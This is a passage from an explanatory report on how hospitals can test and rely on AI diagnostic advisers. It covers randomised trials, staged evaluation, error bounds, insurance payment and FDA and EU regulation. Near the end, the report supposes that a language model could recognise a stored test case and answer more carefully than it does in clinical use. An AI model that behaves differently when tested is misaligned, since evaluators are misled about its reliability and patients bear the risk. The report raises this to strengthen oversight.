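ARISE (2024), another Taiwanese trial, tested AI that alerts cardiologists to STEMI. The median time from arrival to opening the blocked artery was 82 minutes for emergency patients in the AI group and 96 minutes for those in the other group. Only a small fraction of the trial's 43,234 patients had a STEMI, too few to show whether the 14-minute difference saved lives.

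### Language models on paper and in clinics

Most randomised trials of language models as diagnostic advisers have used written cases. In *Towards accurate differential diagnosis with large language models* (2025), McDuff, Schaekermann and colleagues gave 20 doctors 302 difficult published cases and asked for up to ten possible diagnoses. Doctors listed the right diagnosis in 51.7% of cases when they could consult a Google model and 44.4% when they had a search engine. The model alone listed it in 59.1%, so the doctors did not get its full benefit. In the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues mentioned earlier, doctors scored about 75% with conventional resources and 82% to 85% with AI.

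Models also help doctors decide what to do next. In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), Goh, Gallo and colleagues randomised 92 doctors to work through five cases with GPT-4 or with conventional resources. Those with GPT-4 scored 6.5 points higher and took about two minutes longer per case. All of these models are several generations old, so the scores probably understate how well a doctor could do with a current one.

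Whoever writes up a case has already done much of the diagnostic work by choosing the relevant facts. The surgeons in Leeds did the same for de Dombal's program. In a clinic, the doctor has to ask the right questions, examine the patient and decide when to consult the model.

The tool tested in *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) removed that last decision by checking the clinician's notes in the background during the visit. The researchers worked with Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, and OpenAI, whose GPT-4o model powered the tool. It showed a green, yellow or red light. Clinicians could ignore a yellow, but had to read the comment behind a red before going on. The study covered 39,849 visits at 15 clinics, and independent doctors graded a sample of them. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13%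 fewer treatment errors than those without it.

The study involved real patients with ordinary complaints, so it is more informative about daily practice than tests on published puzzles. Its weak point is that the doctors who looked for errors worked from the clinicians' notes, and a tool that comments on notes may improve the notes more than the care. OpenAI also helped Penda run the study, which was a quality improvement project.

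Trials with real patients can also succeed on outcomes other than diagnosis. In the randomised trial of 2,069 patients described earlier, a chatbot that prepares patients for specialist visits shortened consultations by more than a quarter. Shorter consultations are useful to a crowded hospital, but they do not show that the specialists reached the right diagnosis more often.

At follow-up in Nairobi, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance. Most people who visit a primary care clinic recover whatever the clinician does, so a better diagnosis changes the outcome for few of them. A trial would need follow-up answers from nearly 50,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of that size.

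## How institutions can test whether an AI adviser deserves reliance

Few hospitals could run a 50,000-patient trial of every program companies offer them, and most programs would not merit one. Cheaper tests can rule out the bad ones first. An institution could test an AI adviser in five stages and grant permission for limited use after each good result, much as Stiell's team did with the ankle rules.

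| Stage | What it measures | What a good result should permit |
|---|---|---|
| Stored cases with independent diagnoses | accuracy of the tool alone | experiments with clinicians, no patients |
| Clinicians using the tool, with some planted errors | decisions that get better or worse | installing the tool with its advice hidden |
| Silent trial on local patients | false alarms, correct threshold | showing the advice to some clinicians, in a trial |
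| Randomised trial | what happens to patients | routine use for that task and those patients |
| Monitoring after release | whether the results last | renewal of that permission |

The stored cases need diagnoses that come from a source other than the experts the tool will advise, as in the CSE study. Otherwise, the hospital could never find out that the tool is better than those experts. Someone other than the maker should hold the cases and keep them secret, because a company that has already seen them, as R2 had when it tested version 2.2, can raise its score without improving its product.

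Tests of clinicians using the tool have to include wrong advice, because average results can hide the effect of that advice, as they seem to have done in Taylor's trial of CAD. If researchers report the results for right and wrong advice separately, an institution can calculate how accurate the tool must be to do more good than harm. For the residents in Tsai's ECG experiment, that threshold was about 36%. The gap between the threshold and the tool's accuracy on stored cases is how much accuracy the tool can lose on the institution's own patients before it does more harm than good.

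In a silent trial, the tool runs on the hospital's patients but nobody sees its advice. The trial exposes a badly set threshold within weeks. For example, before recalibration, the AI in De Vries's study would have recalled almost half of the women at a Scottish screening service. Even the recalibrated rate of 13% would have stood out, since it means 260 recalls among 2,000 women instead of the service's usual 100. But those 2,000 women would have only about 10 cancers, too few to show whether the AI misses more than the radiologists do. Because nobody sees the advice, the trial also can't show how clinicians would rely on it or whether it would mislead them.

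Randomised trials are necessary because a tool's accuracy doesn't reliably show whether it will help patients. The ankle rules are accurate but changed little at ten hospitals that only taught them, while Epic's sepsis score predicted poorly in Michigan but had favourable results in a randomised project at MetroHealth. The main outcome should be one that a tool cannot improve just by raising more alarms, which is why MASAI's researchers chose interval cancers. A hospital can rely on another hospital's randomised trial instead of running its own if its staff will use the tool in the same way and a silent trial shows that the tool performs similarly on its own patients.

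After release, someone has to count outcomes among all patients, including those the tool cleared, because problem reports alone would never have revealed CAD's lack of benefit. Monitoring also needs a comparison group, or the hospital cannot tell a failing tool from a change in its patients. The hospital could hide the advice in a small random share of cases, but this is hard to defend once a trial has shown a benefit. It is better to have clinicians in those cases record their own diagnosis before they see the advice. This takes some time, but every patient still gets the benefit of the advice. The recorded diagnoses would also show whether clinicians are losing skill or vigilance, as the Polish endoscopists may have.

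### What a clean record proves

Suppose a hospital has used an AI adviser on *n* patients and found no serious error. If the true rate of serious errors is *p*, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record is the one at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. Drug safety specialists use this "rule of three" when nobody in a trial has had a particular side effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, it first appeared in the medical literature in 1975, and regulators now expect companies to use it.

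| Cases without a serious error | 95% upper bound on the error rate | Serious errors still possible per 100,000 patients |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 1,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 100 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 10 |

A doctor who has seen 300 good answers in a row will probably feel sure of the tool, but that record cannot rule out a serious error in one of every hundred patients. That 1% is an upper bound, and the real rate may be far lower. A single error is no reason to panic, because it raises the bound for *n* cases only from 3/*n* to about 4.7/*n*, or from 1% to 1.6% after 300 cases.

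*n* must count only the cases in which the error could have happened. For missed cancers, those are the women who have cancer. At 5 cancers per 1,000 women, 30,000 mammograms contain about 150 cancers, so even if the AI found every one, it might still miss up to 2% of cancers. Three hundred mammograms would contain only one or two cancers, too few to show much about how often the AI misses them. The same limit applies within any group of patients. If 1% of 30,000 patients are children, *n* for children is 300, so even if the AI made no errors on them, its error rate for children might be as high as 1%.

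*Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly researchers looked for harm before relying on a count of zero. If auditors find only half of the serious errors, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The formula also assumes that cases are independent, which is doubtful for software. A program that misreads one image from a particular mammography machine will probably misread the next one too, and good results on 30,000 images from other machines do not rule out such errors.

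Showing that a tool causes rare harm takes even more patients than ruling it out. If doctors fatally misdiagnose 1 patient in 10,000 and the tool doubles that rate, a randomised trial would need about 470,000 patients to have an 80% chance of detecting the increase. No hospital can do this alone, so hospitals that use the same version of a tool should pool their results in a registry.

### Payment while the evidence comes in

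Registries and trials cost money, and insurers have more power than anyone to make sellers and hospitals take part. When Fenton called in 2015 for Medicare to stop paying for CAD, the software accounted for $1 of every $10,000 that Americans spent on health care, according to Imaging Technology News (2015). He acknowledged that digital mammography might have improved radiologists' reading so much that any benefit from CAD had become undetectable, but an undetectable benefit would still be a poor reason to pay for it. Diana Miglioretti, the study's senior author, wanted stronger evidence before insurers pay for a new technology and before patients face extra charges.

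However, if nobody pays for a tool until it has been shown to work in routine care, few practices will use it and the evidence may never be collected. Insurers can avoid this by paying for a limited period, and only at hospitals that help collect the evidence. Medicare already does this for some treatments, under the name "coverage with evidence development".

CAD would have suited such an arrangement well. Fenton's team estimated that 750,000 mammograms, half of them read with CAD, would have been enough to settle whether it helped, and Medicare was already paying for 2.3 million readings with CAD in 2004. Medicare could have restricted the fee to practices that randomly assigned films to be read with or without CAD and reported their results to a cancer registry. The 375,000 readings with CAD would have been about a sixth of the 2004 total, and the answer could have arrived around 2006,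 nine years before Lehman's. Medicare would have had to pay the same for films in both groups so that practices had no financial reason to cheat. The fee should also have had an end date, so that somebody had to make a case for renewing it.

The serious objection to waiting for better evidence is that some women will die because of the delay. In the MASAI trial, radiologists with AI found about 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women than two radiologists without it. At that rate, a programme that screens a million women a year and waits two years would leave about 2,800 cancers to be found later. Some would never have caused harm, but others would have spread in the meantime.

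Waiting for a trial delays any benefit from the AI, but a randomised introduction avoids much of this loss. A large programme can rarely equip all its sites at once, and if it draws lots for which sites go first, half the women may have the AI during the trial. The programme then loses about half of any benefit for two years. Skipping the trial can be worse. CAD spread without one and brought years of fees, and many extra recalls at some clinics, for no measurable benefit. In 2001 nobody knew whether CAD would turn out this way or prove useful, as the AI in the MASAI trial later did.

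The objection is much stronger where no expert is available, as in a rural clinic without a cardiologist. The fair comparison there is with the care patients get now. Such a clinic could reasonably start using a tool after the silent trial, as long as it records what happens to its patients.

### New versions

Evidence from each stage applies only to the version of the tool tested and the use it was tested in, which people easily forget. *Analyzing Barriers and Enablers for the Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence Innovations* (Eltawil, Atalla and colleagues, 2023), a review of attitudes in radiology, presents Povyakalo's analysis of Taylor's data as a randomised trial showing that "a dynamic version of CAD (AI)" helps weaker readers. The experiment used R2's ImageChecker, which predates deep learning, so its results are not evidence about modern AI.

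ImageChecker changed repeatedly, and the FDA lists 26 supplements to its original approval, ranging from new software to the wording of its claims. But 17 years passed between that approval and Lehman's study, and mammography CAD changed slowly enough for her results to remain useful.

Language models leave much less time for evaluation. The evaluation group METR measures a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes in half its attempts. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that time horizons on METR's tasks, mostly software work, are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate they grow tenfold in a year and a thousandfold in three years, the planned length of England's EDITH trial. Over 17 years they would double 57 times. That is not a realistic forecast, but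 it shows that institutions cannot evaluate these models as slowly as CAD was evaluated.

The speed of this trend is better established than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% under every variation tried, while a systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. These figures don't measure diagnosis, and a model could get ten times better at programming without getting any better at reading ECGs. But they do mean that a model in a two-year trial will be long out of date when the results appear.

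Some of the evidence carries over to a new version. What a trial teaches about organising the work, such as who reads what and when the advice appears, may hold for years. The hospital can rerun the stored cases on the new version in a day. It can then run the new version silently beside the old one and review only the cases on which they differ. If the two disagree on 2% of 30,000 patients, that is 600 cases to review. (Reviewers would not see the errors that both versions make, a weakness this method shares with De Bie's comparison of ECG programs.)

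Tests with clinicians need repeating even if the new version is clearly more accurate. The errors that reach patients are roughly

uncaught errors = share of advice that is wrong × share of wrong advice that clinicians accept.

In a hypothetical example, the old version of the software is wrong in 10% of cases and doctors accept 30% of its errors, so 3% of patients are affected. The new version is wrong in only 5% of cases, but doctors have come to trust it and accept 70% of its errors, so 3.5% of patients are affected. Testing the software alone cannot rule out such a result.

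The FDA has its own way of handling frequent updates, the predetermined change control plan. A maker submits the plan along with the device, and the agency reviews both together. Afterwards the maker can carry out the changes in the plan without a new application for each. The FDA's 2024 edition of its guidance on these plans describes three parts:

- a description of the specific changes the maker intends
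- a protocol for developing, testing and releasing them, which covers data, retraining, performance tests and update procedures
- an assessment of the benefits and risks

The maker of a mammography AI might plan to retrain it every year on images from new machines. The protocol would specify in advance the test cases for each new version and the sensitivity and specificity it must reach. The FDA kept this approach in its current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

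This arrangement is sensible because the maker has to set the acceptance criteria before it sees the results. But a protocol that tests only the software will not detect a change in how doctors respond to it. RAPS's *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* describes research by Patryk Dabek and colleagues, who looked at devices from 2023 to 2025 and found that most makers of AI devices had no predetermined change control plan (PCCP).

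### Advisers that outperform their reviewers

Hospitals usually rely on a doctor to overrule bad advice. This improves the result only if the doctor is right more often than the adviser when they disagree, which is less often true as advisers get better. In Chanda's experiment, the doctors scored 82.6% with advice from the model CORA, but would have scored 87.5% if they had adopted all of its answers. In 219 decisions, only the doctor or only CORA had been right at first. The doctors rejected CORA's answer in 92 of these and were right to do so in 31.

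The doctors were still right to think for themselves. They corrected 31 answers, and they would have beaten CORA if they could have told those cases from the other 61. An override is most likely to help when the doctor has information that the adviser lacks, as when an ankle in the 1995 trial was too swollen for the rules to work, or when a patient looks much sicker than the record suggests. A doctor who has the same facts as the AI and only weighs them differently is in the position of Meehl's experts, who usually did worse than the formula.

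Hospitals should also treat an override that adds a test differently from one that cancels an AI's warning. They can let doctors add tests freely, since an unnecessary ankle X-ray costs little. Cancelling a warning can lead to a patient's death, so the hospital should ask for a written reason, as the imaging departments did in the trial of the Canadian neck rule. It can later compare the reasons with what happened to the patients and learn which kinds of override to encourage.

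If the adviser is better at some cases and worse at others, reliance should depend on the type of case. Doctors already think this way. Eltawil and colleagues describe a survey of 88 doctors outside radiology in Melbourne. For a simple scan, 35% preferred a radiologist's opinion to an AI report, and for a complex scan 95% did. But a case that is complex for a person may be easy for an AI, and the reverse, so the hospital should go by measured error rates. It also has to sort the cases by something it knows at the time. Nobody knows in advance which patients have a rare heart rhythm, but everyone can see that the program has reported one. For computer ECG reading, the studies described earlier would support something like this:

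| Computer reading | Reliance | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Normal, patient without chest pain | review can wait, with random checks | few normal readings hide an emergency |
| Normal, patient with chest pain | doctor looks at once | in McLaren's study, the program called 4% of emergencies normal |
| Atrial fibrillation, before starting an anticoagulant | expert confirms | about one in ten readings was wrong in the later audits |
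| A rarer abnormal rhythm | doctor reads the tracing afresh | more reports wrong than right |

Each type of case needs its own evidence. A program may have a clean record on 30,000 ECGs, but at the rates in De Bie's comparison, only about 830 of them would come from patients with a rarer abnormal rhythm. The bound for those patients is therefore 0.36%, rather than the 0.01% for the whole set. The hospital must also choose the types before it looks at the results, because if it tries enough ways of dividing the cases, it will find some group in which the AI seems flawless.

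Random checks continue to provide evidence on the types of case that nobody routinely checks. If a hospital relies on the AI alone for 1,000 patients a month and an expert reviews one in 20, the hospital collects 600 checked cases a year, enough to lower the bound to 0.5%. When the expert and the AI disagree, further tests or the patient's later course should determine which was right.

### The rules in force

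American law also depends on the reviewing doctor. In 2016 Congress removed some decision-support software from the FDA's control. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued on 6 January and again in revised form on 29 January, explains how the agency applies the law. Software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from equipment such as an electrocardiograph.
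- It works with medical information such as symptoms, test results and guidelines.
- It gives a health professional recommendations and does not direct or replace the professional's judgement.
- It lets the professional review the basis of each recommendation independently, so that they need not rely mainly on the software.

CAD and computer ECG reading fail the first condition and remain devices. FDA officials Faruq and Deoras add in their presentation *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026) that an alarm for sepsis or stroke is also a device, because the decision is urgent. A program that suggests diagnoses from a patient's symptoms, vital signs and laboratory values can avoid being classed as a device. If it names a single diagnosis, it fails the third condition, but the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules when only that diagnosis is clinically appropriate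 and the program meets the other conditions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) points out that the agency does not define "clinically appropriate".

The FDA accepts a note that CAD has placed twelve marks on a mammogram as medical information. A program that would need FDA oversight to analyze the mammogram itself could therefore use CAD's marks without that oversight, even though nearly all of them are false.

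The fourth condition is a larger problem. The FDA recognises automation bias and reasons that it gets worse under time pressure, so it counts software that gives urgent advice as a device. That reasoning is sound but incomplete. Planted errors misled the doctors in the Pakistani trial despite their training, and Chanda's doctors sometimes accepted wrong answers even though they could read the passages that CORA cited. The FDA can check that software makes review possible, but a hospital has to find out whether its doctors review the advice and catch the errors.

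Hospitals can expect less help from the FDA than before. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) reports that the agency issued its new guidance without asking for public comment, and that Commissioner Makary said the guidance should "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation". On 7 January the FDA also withdrew its 2017 guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to Sheppard Mullin's *“Deregulation” on the Menu* (2026). The FDA still recommends that makers of unregulated software describe their validation studies in plain language, but a hospital can require this as a condition of purchase.

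The European Union is slowly adding duties for makers of medical AI. Its AI Act treats AI in medical devices as high-risk when device law requires an outside body to assess the product. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* reports that the political agreement of May 2026 left this in place. Makers of high-risk systems will have to manage risks, test accuracy, keep records and design the systems so that people can oversee them. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, which White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains include medical devices. Until then, European device law continues to apply without them.

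Systems already on the market by those dates come under the new duties only if their makers significantly change the design afterwards, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. This means hospitals don't have to replace working equipment. It also gives makers a reason to delay major improvements, and a buyer in early 2028 may get a product that never has to meet the new duties.

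### Where the analogy fails

CAD had one well-understood use, but a general-purpose language model has no fixed use, so an institution that approves the model as a whole approves anything its staff may ask it. The institution should instead approve specific tasks, such as suggesting diagnoses for adults with abdominal pain, and test each one. Keeping staff to the approved tasks will be hard. According to Morgenstern, doctors applied even the Canadian head rule, which is short enough to fit on a card, to patients it was never meant for.

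Open-ended advice is also harder to score. A CAD mark either falls on a cancer or does not, but a page of advice may give the right diagnosis, recommend a dangerous dose and omit the most important test. Before anyone can apply the 3/*n* bound, reviewers must agree on what counts as a serious error and read every page closely enough to notice one. Omissions will be the hardest errors to notice, as they were when CAD left a cancer unmarked.

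Over-reading works because there is time between the printout and the treatment. An AI agent that orders tests or sends referrals by itself removes that interval. An institution could start by letting the agent take only steps that staff can easily undo, and limit how many it takes before someone checks them. Silent trials help less here because an agent's second step depends on the result of its first, which nobody carries out in a silent trial, so researchers would learn only how it begins a case.

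The staged path also depends on a tool behaving the same in a test as in use. ImageChecker could not distinguish an archived film from a new one. A language model, however, might recognise from a tidy case history that it is being tested, and answer more carefully than it would in clinical use. Good results on stored cases would then overstate its reliability. Silent trials on live records and random checks after release are harder to recognise as tests. If a model does clearly worse on those than on stored cases of similar difficulty, the institution should withdraw permissions until it knows why.

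Advice is hardest to test when no biopsy or follow-up can settle the question. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tasks of this kind. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Human judgement is probably a good enough standard for now, because the models are behind. If they overtake the people who grade them, the graders will mark the best answers wrong, and there will be no outside evidence like the CSE study's to correct the graders. An institution can still use such an adviser's arguments and check them one by one, but it has no sound basis for letting the adviser act unchecked.
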